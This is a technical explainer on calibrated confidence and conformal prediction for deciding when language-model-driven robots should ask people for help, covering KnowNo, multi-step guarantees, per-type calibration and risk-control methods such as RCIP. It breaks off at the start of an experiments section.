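# Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction for deciding when robots should ask humans for help

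## How a robot's confidence is measured and calibrated

Many robots now take instructions in everyday language and use a language model to decide what to do. Such a robot can misread an instruction, or settle on an unsafe plan, and carry it out with no outward sign of trouble. Engineers would like it to stop and ask a person in exactly those cases. Deferral is the robot's decision to ask, or to hand over to a person, instead of acting alone. It requires a number that measures the model's confidence and a rule for using that number to choose between acting and asking. Much recent research takes the rule from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 textbook.

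*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that later work has reused. Someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot guesses and picks the metal one, it may ruin the microwave or start a fire. A robot that asked about every instruction would avoid this risk but save its owner little work. The owner wants a robot that asks which bowl to use when there are two and proceeds without asking when there is only one.

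### Two kinds of robot

Ren and colleagues' robot uses a language planner, in which a language model chooses the next step in words or code and separate skills carry it out. A camera and an object detector first turn the scene into text ("a plastic bowl, a metal bowl, a microwave"). The language model receives this text with the instruction and picks a step such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", which a lower-level controller converts into arm movements. Confidence here applies to the choice of step and does not cover the detector mistaking metal for plastic or the gripper dropping the bowl.

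*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model as a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. The model doesn't list candidate steps, so the natural quantity to estimate is instead the probability that the current attempt will succeed. Some of these models, such as OpenVLA, encode each movement as a handful of tokens (the units in which language models produce text), one for each dimension of the motion. Others use flow matching to generate a smooth, continuous trajectory without tokens. This difference determines which confidence measures an engineer can use.

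### Where a confidence number comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities are hard to use as a confidence score for whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it depends heavily on length, and a wordy correct plan can score below a terse wrong one. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four different candidate steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds "E) an option not listed here". The model is then asked for the letter of the correct option. Each answer is now one token long, so the probabilities of the five letters can serve as the scores. However, a model can favour certain letters regardless of the options they label. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured D and E over A and B.

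For vision-language-action models that output movements as tokens, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the tokens the model selected for its next movement. This average measures certainty about the movement, but they use it to estimate the chance of completing the task. The two can differ. For example, after an irreversible failure, the chance of success is zero, but the model may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

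An engineer can measure confidence without access to the model's probabilities by running the model many times and scoring each option by the share of runs that chose it. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 runs per decision, varying the worked examples in the prompt. It performed well at some settings, but it took 20 times the computation, and in some scenes none of the 20 runs picked the correct option, which therefore scored zero. If the model answers in free text, the engineer must also decide which answers count as the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that this is harder for actions than for sentences, because two actions are equivalent only if their consequences are equivalent, which depends on the task.

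The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage. Lin and colleagues report that these percentages tend to be high, round numbers, and that training models to please human raters may make this worse. In their own experiments, on four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) proposes asking embodied agents for their confidence at two stages, perception and action. Having both might help a robot decide what to do next. In the bowl example, a robot should look again if it is unsure whether a bowl is metal, but it has to ask if it is unsure which bowl its owner meant.

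Finally, engineers can train a separate predictor. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for flow-matching models, which have no action tokens to read probabilities from. It estimates how familiar the current situation is, given the successful demonstrations that taught the robot its task. The method attaches a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment of every demonstration and trains a small network to predict the string from the robot model's internal features. Because the strings are random, the best prediction for a kind of situation that occurred n times is the mean of its n strings, and the average squared size of that mean is proportional to 1/n. The network's outputs are therefore smaller for more familiar situations. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. A simple curve, fitted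 to a modest number of labelled successes and failures, then converts the running score into a probability of success.

### When the provider hides token probabilities

The letter method relies on token probabilities ("logprobs"), which have become harder to get from leading commercial models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, developer documentation current in November 2026, states that this interface to the Claude models ignores requests for logprobs and leaves the field empty. Microsoft's documentation lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying the same of the GPT-5 series. Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*,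 a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that newer models did not return them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply said that models in the 3.X series no longer return them, by design.

Repeated sampling and stated percentages still work after such a change, since both need only the model's text. The Anthropic interface returns one answer per request, so 20 samples require 20 requests. A separately trained predictor also still works if it uses only the scene, the instruction and the answers, but one that reads the model's internal features, as Huang and colleagues' does, needs the model's weights. Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can use all of these methods, including the letter method.

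### Calibration

A confidence score helps a robot decide when to ask for help only if its values have a reliable meaning. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the robot is right, so that about 80% of the cases given 80% confidence turn out right. Formally, if C is the reported confidence and Y = 1 means success, calibration requires P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c. A robot is overconfident when it succeeds less often than its confidence implies, for instance in only 60 of 100 cases given 80% confidence.

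The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is computed by grouping trials into bins by reported confidence, finding the gap between each bin's average confidence and its success rate, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of trials in each bin. A common correction is Platt scaling, which passes each raw score c through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(αc + β))), with α and β fitted to labelled outcomes. Huang and colleagues use this kind of curve in their last step.

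A well-calibrated confidence score may still not help a robot decide when to ask for help. A robot that succeeds in 91% of its attempts and reports 91% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't distinguish the attempts that will fail. Huang and colleagues tested a nearly identical case on a simulated benchmark. A predictor that always reported the average success rate had a calibration error of 0.017, lower than the 0.062 of their own method. But on a measure of how well the score separates failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the constant predictor scored 0.5 and their method scored 0.876. This second measure matters at least as much for deferral, because a robot must be able to tell likely failures from likely successes to ask in the right cases.

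Suppose a designer skips calibration and has the robot act whenever its top option scores at least 0.8. If options with such scores are right only 60% of the time for this model on these tasks, 40% of the robot's unassisted actions will be mistakes. Changing the model or prompt can change that error rate even if the threshold stays the same.

Ren and colleagues measured the error in raw confidence scores using a rule that adds options to a set, starting with the most confident, until their total confidence reaches a target. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. To get correct plans in 76% of trials, they had to set the target to 58%. When they set it to 75%, the robot asked for help at 87% of steps. The raw scores made the robot too cautious in this test, but the direction and size of such an error can be found only by checking the scores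 against labelled examples.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses such examples to set the threshold. It then outputs a prediction set, which contains the options whose confidence meets that threshold. In the basic scheme, the robot acts if the set has one option and asks for help if it has several. The designer chooses a tolerated miss rate ε, and the procedure aims to include the right option in the set in at least a share 1 − ε of cases. The share of cases in which the set includes the right option is called the coverage.

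"Split" means keeping the calibration set (the labelled examples used to set the threshold) separate from the model's training data. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect N calibration cases, each with a scene, an instruction, the candidate options and a label for the right one.
2. Score each case as one minus the model's confidence in the right option. A case where the model gave the right option 0.9 scores 0.1, and one where it gave 0.2 scores 0.8, so high scores mark the cases the model handled badly.
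3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. In a new case, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

Suppose N = 19 and ε = 0.10. The rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose q is 0.85, the value in an illustration in *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024). The robot then keeps every option with confidence of at least 0.15. For the bowl instruction, the model's confidences in its five options are as follows:

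| Option | Confidence | At least 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | stays |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | stays |
| Third candidate step | 0.08 | drops out |
| Fourth candidate step | 0.05 | drops out |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | drops out |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl its owner means. It asks even though it is much more confident in the plastic bowl, because the right option in the calibration set sometimes had confidence as low as 0.15, so an option at 0.30 can't be ruled out. A model that gave the right options higher confidence during calibration would produce a stricter threshold. If the 18th score had been 0.60, only options at 0.40 or above would remain, and the robot would put the plastic bowl in without asking.

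If the threshold is high and the model spreads its confidence across many options, no option may reach the threshold. Ren and colleagues have the robot ask for help in this case too, since their rule lets it act only when the set contains exactly one option. A low target miss rate, ε, also requires enough calibration cases. With 19 cases and ε = 0.04, the rank is 20, but there is no 20th score, so the only safe choice is to keep every option. The smallest workable ε is 1/(N + 1), which is 5% with 19 cases. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 cases.

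### Why coverage follows

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Cases drawn independently from one fixed population of scenes and instructions satisfy this assumption.

If the right option in the new case were revealed, it would have a score too, making 20 scores, 19 old and one new. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The right option is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no larger than q, the 18th smallest of the old scores, which means the new score is among the 18 smallest of all 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. (Ties between scores can only raise it.) For general N and ε, the same count gives a probability of ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/(N + 1), which is never below 1 − ε.

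The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, and whether the confidence came from token probabilities, repeated samples or a stated percentage. A poor score does, however, lead to larger sets and more questions. GPT-3.5, which is biased toward the letters D and E, still reached Ren and colleagues' target of 85% in a set of kitchen tasks, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. Liang and colleagues warn that a model with weak reasoning can add irrelevant or even unsafe options to the set. Sampled scores can even make the robot ask every time. If the right option got no votes in just two of the 19 calibration cases, the 18th score is 1 and the threshold is zero, so every option stays in the set.

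Exchangeability is a serious restriction for a robot. The steps of a single task violate it because what the robot sees at step five depends on what it did at step four. Lin and colleagues make this point about language-model agents in general. Moving the robot to a new kitchen can also violate exchangeability by causing distribution shift, which means that the conditions of use differ from those of calibration.

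### What the guarantee averages over

Even when exchangeability holds, the coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases but not necessarily for each case or type of case. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear and 20% are ambiguous, and the prediction set contains the right option for 95% of the clear instructions but only 70% of the ambiguous ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which meets a 90% target even though coverage is lowest for the ambiguous instructions, which are the reason people want the robot to ask questions.

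Coverage is also averaged over tasks where the robot asks for help and tasks where it acts alone, so 90% coverage does not guarantee that the robot is right 90% of the time when it acts alone. If it asks in 60 of 100 tasks and all ten misses fall among the other 40, coverage is still 90%, but a quarter of its unassisted actions are wrong.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but a real robot uses only one of them. With 19 cases and continuous scores, about one calibration set in a hundred leaves the robot with true coverage of 70% or less. With 400 cases, the number Ren and colleagues used, about one set in a hundred leaves it with 86% or less. They also tightened the threshold so that their target would hold for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half.

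## The proof that asking for help yields a chosen rate of success

Coverage describes sets of options, but a robot's owner cares whether the right bowl ends up in the microwave. Ren and colleagues connected the two in KnowNo, the source of the microwave example, by letting a person pick the right option from the set. They proved that if the sets contain the right option in at least a share 1 − ε of tasks, the robot and the person together complete at least that share. The proof takes a few lines for a task with one decision and needs one more idea for tasks with many. The result applies to a real kitchen only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

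### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo queries the language model twice for each decision. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the Coke in the drawer, and the kitchen has two closed drawers. The first prompt describes the scene, shows a few worked examples from other scenes and asks for four possible next steps that differ in meaning. If the list included two wordings of the same plan, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it", the model would split its confidence between them, and the robot would seem unsure when it had no real choice to make.

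The software then adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles all five options before lettering them, so that the model's bias toward certain letters doesn't always favour the same kind of option. The second prompt asks the model for the letter of the correct option, and the software keeps the options that pass the calibrated threshold. If several remain, it shows them to the person or asks a plain question based on them. For example, if the robot can't tell which plate a toy jar of peanut butter belongs on, it can ask whether the person likes peanut butter. The person picks the correct option, or stops the robot if that option isn't there.

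The proof needs the added option, "not listed", because the model's four candidates may all be wrong, and then no threshold could put a right answer in the set. With "not listed" as the fifth option, one of the options is always right. If "not listed" is in the set and is the right answer, the person tells the robot what to do instead.

Scoring letters also removes the penalty that sentence probabilities place on long answers. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token plan scores 0.59 and an equally good fifteen-token plan scores only 0.21. Ren and colleagues measured the difference in simulated tasks with blocks and bowls by calibrating on sentence probabilities instead. The options varied most in length when the request was vague about numbers ("a few blocks"). In those tasks, the average set grew from 2.17 options to 4.06, and the robot asked for help every time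 instead of 79% of the time. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not help, so length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the model's confidence is also more accurate when the question is multiple-choice.

### One decision

Consider a task with one decision and one right option. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If the set contains the right option and some others, the person picks the right one. The task can therefore fail only when the right option is missing from the set, and calibration keeps the probability of that at or below ε. With ε = 0.15, the robot and the person complete at least 85% of tasks.

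This argument does not limit how many questions the robot asks, and the guaranteed success rate applies to the robot and the person together. In the food-sorting test, the planner's first choices gave a correct plan in 41% of trials, and asking questions raised this to 76%.

The theorem also counts two very different outcomes as failures. If a single wrong option remains, the robot carries it out without asking, which is over-stepping. If several wrong options remain, the person sees that none of them fits and stops the robot, which wastes time but does no damage. The theorem limits only the total rate of failure, to ε, so it gives no tighter limit on over-stepping alone.

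### Many decisions

A robot that sorts three items of food makes several decisions, and calibrating on single decisions no longer works because each step depends on the ones before it. Misses also accumulate. If each step had 85% coverage and misses were independent, all ten sets in a ten-step task would contain the right option in only about 20% of tasks (0.85¹⁰).

Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case. Separate tasks can still be independent draws from one population. For each calibration task, a person labels the right option at every step, on the assumption that the robot did the right thing at all earlier steps. The confidence of the sequence is then the lowest confidence that the model gave to a right option anywhere in it. If the right options in a three-step task had confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the sequence has confidence 0.35 and its score is 0.65. The threshold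 1 − q then follows from the N scores as before. (Labelling 400 tasks in this way took about four hours.)

This gives a threshold for complete sequences, and a robot in the middle of a task hasn't seen the later steps. But the lowest of several numbers reaches a threshold exactly when every one of them does. In symbols, with f_t for the model's confidence in the right option at step t,

min(f_1, …, f_T) ≥ 1 − q if and only if f_t ≥ 1 − q at every step t.

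The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at each step, and the sets it builds along the way match the set it would have built if it had seen the whole sequence in advance. Averaging confidence across steps would not have this property, because high confidence at a later step could make up for low confidence now, and the robot would have to know its later confidence to decide what to keep.

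The calibration tasks all followed right actions, so the proof must also cover a robot that makes a mistake and ends up in situations that no calibration task contained. If every right option in a new task reaches the threshold, the robot does the right thing at step 1, alone or after asking. At step 2 it therefore sees what a calibration task would have shown, so it does the right thing again, and so on to the end. In the remaining tasks, at least one right option falls short of the threshold. The proof counts all of these tasks as failures, whatever the robot does afterwards, and calibration keeps their share at or below ε.

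Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the argument to teams of robots. The robots choose actions in turn, so five robots working for four time steps make a sequence of 20 decisions, and the lowest confidence among the 20 determines the score. When a robot is left with several options, the team can first redo the time step in a different order and ask a person only after a fixed number of attempts. The researchers argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration missions also use varying orders. This argument seems to have a gap, because the team stops at the first order that leads to no question, so the order is picked for its outcome rather than at random. Under the new order, a set that held the right option and a wrong one may shrink to the wrong one alone, and the robot then makes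 a mistake instead of asking for help.

### Dividing the error budget

The older way to cover a sequence is to divide ε among its steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step. A limit of 15% over ten steps leaves 1.5% for each, so each step needs 98.5% coverage. Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used this method for vehicles that predict the movements of others nearby, and noted that it may be too cautious. According to the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a 95% target requires 99% coverage per step over five steps and 99.75% over twenty, and the prediction ranges are often too wide to be informative.

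How much unnecessary caution this causes depends on how the misses are spread across tasks. In 1,000 ten-step tasks, a divided budget allows 15 misses at each step. If every miss falls on a different task, 150 tasks fail, which is the limit. If the same 15 confusing tasks produce the misses at every step, only 15 tasks fail, and the robot has asked many questions to reach a 98.5% success rate when its owner wanted 85%. The lowest-confidence score accounts for this clustering because it is computed over whole tasks. When misses are independent, it helps very little, raising the allowed miss rate per step only from 1.5% to about 1.6%.

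Scoring each sequence by its lowest confidence also has a drawback, because all steps then share one threshold. If one step in ten is always hard, the low confidences at that step pull the threshold down for the nine easy ones, and the robot asks about options it could have dismissed. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in trajectory prediction. It weights each time step's error before taking the largest, and it needs a separate set of calibration trajectories to fit the weights. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps the lowest-confidence score and retrains the language model to produce smaller sets, because questions become frequent when the target success rate is high.

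### Several acceptable options

Someone who asks for a soda may be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite, so there is no single right option to score. Ren and colleagues treat the acceptable option in which the model has the highest confidence as the right one, and the proof then works as before. Checking only this option is enough, because if it falls short of the threshold, every other acceptable option does too.

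With several steps, the acceptable plans form a tree. A robot that has to pick up three blocks may take them in any order, and the acceptable options at step 2 depend on which block it took first. Calibration follows only one branch, taking the acceptable option with the highest confidence at each step. The person therefore has to choose the highest-ranked acceptable option whenever the robot asks, which is why KnowNo lists the options in order of confidence. If the person picks the green block when the blue one listed above it was just as good, the robot leaves the branch that the calibration covered.

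The rule for asking also becomes wasteful. If the set contains only the Coke and the Sprite, the robot asks because there are two options, even though it could have brought either.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

The basic guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so a robot whose calibration set happens to contain unusually easy tasks can fall short of its target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to choose a threshold that works for nearly all calibration sets, and KnowNo uses a version of his result.

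Suppose a designer has N = 400 calibration tasks, wants 99% confidence that the robot will meet a target success rate of 85%, and sets q to the v-th largest calibration score. The true miss rate exceeds 15% only if fewer than v of the 400 scores come from the highest-scoring 15% of all tasks. The number that do follows a binomial distribution with 400 trials and probability 0.15, so it averages 60. Ordinary calibration at ε = 0.15 gives v = 60, and just under half of all calibration sets would contain fewer than 60 such scores and leave the robot below its target. To bring that share under 1%, the designer has to lower v to 44.

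The 44th largest score corresponds to an error level of 44/401, or about 0.11 instead of 0.15. The designer calibrates as if aiming for 89% coverage to be 99% sure of getting at least 85%. Ren and colleagues express the same calculation with a Beta distribution. Over repeated draws of the calibration set, true coverage follows Beta(N + 1 − v, v), which here is Beta(357, 44). Its mean is 0.89 and its 1st percentile is about 0.85. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the Beta distribution is exact when the scores are continuous and otherwise gives a lower bound on coverage.

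The stricter level lowers the threshold, which makes the sets larger and the robot ask more questions. More calibration data reduces this effect. With 100 calibration tasks the designer would have to calibrate at about 0.07, and with 1,000 at about 0.12. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 cases for most purposes. With a 90% target, that many cases typically give true coverage between 88% and 92%.

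### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the person answers correctly every time the robot asks, and studies with human participants have examined this assumption. The theorem also makes three assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

The description of the scene has to be right, since the planner's confidence doesn't account for the detector's errors. In the food-sorting test, the detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues didn't put such items in the same scene. That was reasonable for a test of the planner, but the result applies only to tables without look-alikes.

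The robot must also carry out the skill that the planner chooses. In the office kitchen, about 86% of the low-level actions worked. The plan was right in 87% of the tasks, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of them. An owner would notice only whether the task was completed. If plans and movements fail independently, an 85% guarantee for the plan and an 86% success rate for movements imply a success rate of about 73% for the whole task.

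New tasks have to come from the same population as the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues ensured this by sampling both at random from lists of objects and phrasings they had written for the purpose. For a robot in a home, they imagine a period of data collection in which the user gives instructions and then states what each one meant. No calculation on the calibration set can establish whether the household's tasks over the following year will resemble those from that period.

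### Small sets and frequent questions

Ren and colleagues also describe their method as minimising human help. They rely on a theorem from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). Under this theorem, keeping every option that scores above a fixed threshold produces the smallest average set of any rule with the same coverage, provided that the scores are the options' true probabilities. Each added option increases a set's size by one and adds coverage equal to the option's true probability, so adding the most probable options first, in whichever tasks they occur, reaches the target coverage with the fewest options.

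If the scores differ from the true probabilities, the threshold can admit options in the wrong order. Coverage still holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary. Ren and colleagues suggest that large language models' scores may be close to the true probabilities, but GPT-3.5's can't have been in their own tests, because it was biased toward the letters D and E.

Even with perfect scores, a small average set doesn't mean few questions. If every task has three options with true probabilities of 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14, and the target is 86%, the rule with the smallest average set keeps the top two options every time, so the robot asks in every task. Another robot could act on the top option in 47% of tasks and show all three options in the other 53%. It would also reach 86%, with a slightly larger average of 2.07 options, but would ask only about half as often.

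Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, worked out this alternative in general. If the only aim is to have as few sets with several options as possible, the best rule gives the top answer alone when the model is confident enough in it and the full list otherwise. They also devised a compromise that weighs both aims, and they compared the rules on exam questions with four answers each, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B at 95% coverage:

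| Aim of the rule | Average number of options | Share of sets with several options |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average set | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Fewest sets with several options | 2.63 | 54.4% |
| Compromise | 2.48 | 58.7% |

If these had been a robot's decisions, the robot would have asked for help in 67.5% of them under KnowNo's rule and in 58.7% under the compromise, whose lists were barely longer. The size of the gain may not carry over to household tasks, because these were exam questions. Which rule is better also depends on whether interruptions or longer lists bother people more. Ren and colleagues named fewer interruptions as a goal for future work.

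### Coverage and safety

The theorem limits how many tasks fail, but not which ones. Suppose a robot with a 95% guarantee carries out 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are hazardous. It could fail all 50 hazardous tasks and still meet the guarantee by completing the other 950 correctly.

The kitchen test in which Ren and colleagues used the microwave example had almost exactly these proportions. They drew instructions evenly from seven types, one of which was requests that could lead to unsafe actions, so these made up about 14% of the tasks. The target allowed failures in 15% of tasks, so the guarantee would have held even if the robot had mishandled every unsafe request. There is no sign that it did, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

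Misses may be concentrated in rare types of task, because rare types have little influence on the threshold. Sadinle and colleagues give an example in which one class makes up 95% of cases and the other 5%. Sets with high overall coverage can include the right answer for nearly every member of the common class and still miss it for many members of the rare one. Whether this happens with hazardous household tasks depends on the model. A planner that gives the safe option high confidence whenever a stove is involved would miss less often on those tasks than on others. Finding out requires counting misses separately for hazardous tasks.

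In the theorem, the right option is the one the person intended, even if it is dangerous. If the owner wants the metal bowl in the microwave, a robot that puts it there has succeeded by this measure.

A case can be covered even when the robot should have asked for help. In one kitchen task, there were a Sprite and a Coke on the counter and two drawers, and the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer. Only putting the Coke in the top drawer reached the threshold, so KnowNo did not ask. The person happened to mean that, so the task counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the task would have been one of the failures that the target success rate allows.

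### Guarantees for each type of task

No practical method can guarantee coverage for every task, though such a guarantee would solve the problem of hidden hazards. Vovk proved that a method with guaranteed coverage for each individual input, whatever the population, must have at least a 1 − ε probability of including each option, for nearly all inputs that don't recur exactly. With five options and ε = 0.15, the set would contain at least 4.25 options on average, so the robot would ask for help almost all the time.

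The guarantee can hold separately for each type of task. The designer sorts the calibration tasks into types, computes a threshold for each type from that type's tasks alone, and has the robot use the threshold for the current task's type. The counting argument then applies within each type, so each type's miss rate stays below its limit. The limits can differ, for example 1% for hazardous tasks and 15% for the rest.

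For this, the robot has to recognise the type of task before it acts. The proof allows any rule that uses only the scene and the instruction, such as flagging every task with a stove or microwave present. But the stricter limit then applies only to the tasks the rule flags, and a hazard it overlooks gets the ordinary threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant for types that depend on the right answer, which the robot doesn't know in advance, where each candidate option has to meet the threshold for its own type. A designer could use this to ensure that the robot rarely leaves out the stove option when it is the right one. It would do less to prevent the more dangerous error of turning on the stove when the owner wanted something else, because only the ordinary miss rate limits that error.

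The main drawback is the amount of labelled data required. If 5% of tasks are hazardous, 400 random calibration tasks include about 20 hazardous ones, too few for a miss rate much below 5%. A miss rate of 1% requires 99 hazardous tasks, and the designer would have to label about 2,000 random tasks to find them. To be 99% sure of that rate with one fixed calibration set, the designer needs 459 hazardous tasks, or about 9,200 random ones. Labelling that many would take about 92 hours at the pace at which Ren and colleagues labelled multi-step tasks.

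A designer can collect calibration data faster by seeking out hazardous tasks, because only those enter the calculation. The tasks collected must still resemble those the robot will meet. If there are too few, the only valid threshold keeps every option, so the robot asks before every hazardous task. Some owners would want that anyway, and they could get it without calibration by using a fixed rule, such as always asking before using the stove.

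## Decision rules that limit questions or weigh the cost of errors

KnowNo's guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks, and it counts a ruined microwave and a soda in the wrong drawer as one failure each. The person who runs the robot may care more about how often it interrupts people or how serious its mistakes are. Researchers have developed two kinds of rules that account for such concerns. Risk control keeps the calibration set and the guarantee but lets the designer choose which quantity to limit. Expected-cost rules assign a cost to each kind of mistake and to each question, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

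### Testing thresholds one at a time

Risk control begins with a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly a task went. The risk is the average loss over the population of tasks, and the designer wants a threshold that keeps it below a limit α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes coverage as a special case of risk control. If the loss is 1 when the prediction set omits the right option and 0 otherwise, the risk is the miss rate.

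Conformal prediction can find its threshold by sorting scores because lowering the threshold only adds options, so the miss rate never rises. Other losses may not move in one direction. One example is the share of unassisted actions that are wrong. Demanding more confidence before the robot acts alone removes some wrong actions but also some right ones, so this share may rise or fall. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure that works for such losses too.

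1. List the candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, state the hypothesis that its true risk is above α.
3. Run the calibration tasks and compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the true risk were exactly α.
4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are low enough to reject the hypothesis, after a correction for the number of tests.

Suppose there are 400 calibration tasks and the limit is a 15% failure rate. A threshold with a true failure rate of 15% would produce about 60 failures. If the designer tests only one threshold and accepts a 1% chance of approving a bad one, the threshold passes with 43 failures or fewer. Testing 100 thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of tests, so each threshold needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 and passes only with 34 failures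 or fewer.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty when the designer can guess which thresholds are safest. The designer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from most cautious to boldest, then tests each at the full 1% level and stops at the first that fails. A bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 1% chance of happening. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments, this method certified bolder settings than Bonferroni did.

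With probability at least 1 − δ (99% in the example), all surviving thresholds simultaneously have a risk below α. The designer can therefore choose among them by any criterion, even by reusing the same calibration data, and the obvious choice is the one that leads to the fewest questions. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, choose a threshold this way for models that control motion directly.

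The procedure can also limit the error rate among only the cases a model handles alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an image classifier that could decline to label a photograph, limiting errors to at most 15% of the photographs it did label. The equivalent for a robot would be to limit the share of unassisted actions that are wrong, which coverage does not do.

### Limiting wrong actions and questions together

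*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which uses Learn-then-Test to limit two risks at once: how often the robot's set omits the right action and how often the robot asks for help.

RCIP's robot predicts what a person intends and works out the best action for each possible intent. In one example from the paper, a person has started sorting objects into three bins, one for vegetables, one for toys and one for orange things, and the robot has to place a carrot. "Vegetables" and "orange things" lead to different bins, so the robot asks. If the likely intents were instead "vegetables" and "produce", both would lead to the same bin, and the robot would not need to ask. RCIP therefore adds up the confidence of all intents that lead to the same action and builds its set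 from actions. As in KnowNo, the robot acts only if the set has one action. If the set is empty, however, the robot stops instead of asking, and the task counts as a failure.

Calibration searches over the confidence threshold and the temperature, which makes the predictor's confidence scores more extreme or more even. If a predictor is overconfident, evening out its scores can raise the confidence of a correct intent that it ranked second. The designer can then use a higher threshold and get smaller sets. Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 thresholds with each of five temperatures on 400 calibration scenarios.

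Each pair of settings has to pass two tests, one for wrong actions and one for questions. A pair is unacceptable if either risk exceeds its limit, so the procedure uses the larger of the two p-values. If that value is small, the designer can reject both null hypotheses and trust that both risks are within their limits.

In tasks with several steps, RCIP uses the lowest confidence in the sequence, as KnowNo does, and the limit on questions becomes weaker. The calibration tasks include only correct actions, and a robot may ask much more often after a wrong one, so the proof adds the limit on wrong actions to the limit on questions. If these limits are 15% and 20%, the robot is guaranteed only to ask questions in at most 35% of tasks. To guarantee at most 20%, a designer has to calibrate the question limit at 5%.

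Sometimes no setting passes the tests for both the wrong-action rate and the help rate. One of Lidard and colleagues' simulated robots was right in only 59% of tasks when it never asked for help, so no threshold could give it both a help rate of zero and a wrong-action rate below 15%. As the researchers tightened both limits, fewer settings passed, until none did. When no setting passes, the robot's owner has to accept more questions or more mistakes, or find a better predictor.

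More calibration data may also help, since a threshold that meets the limits can still fail a test. For example, a threshold with a true failure rate of 12% meets a 15% limit, but it would typically produce about 48 failures in 400 tasks, and passing even a single test requires 43 or fewer.

### What the experiments with two limits found

Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo's conformal rule, which they gave the same list of intents, and with a robot that never asks. They ran two tests in simulation:

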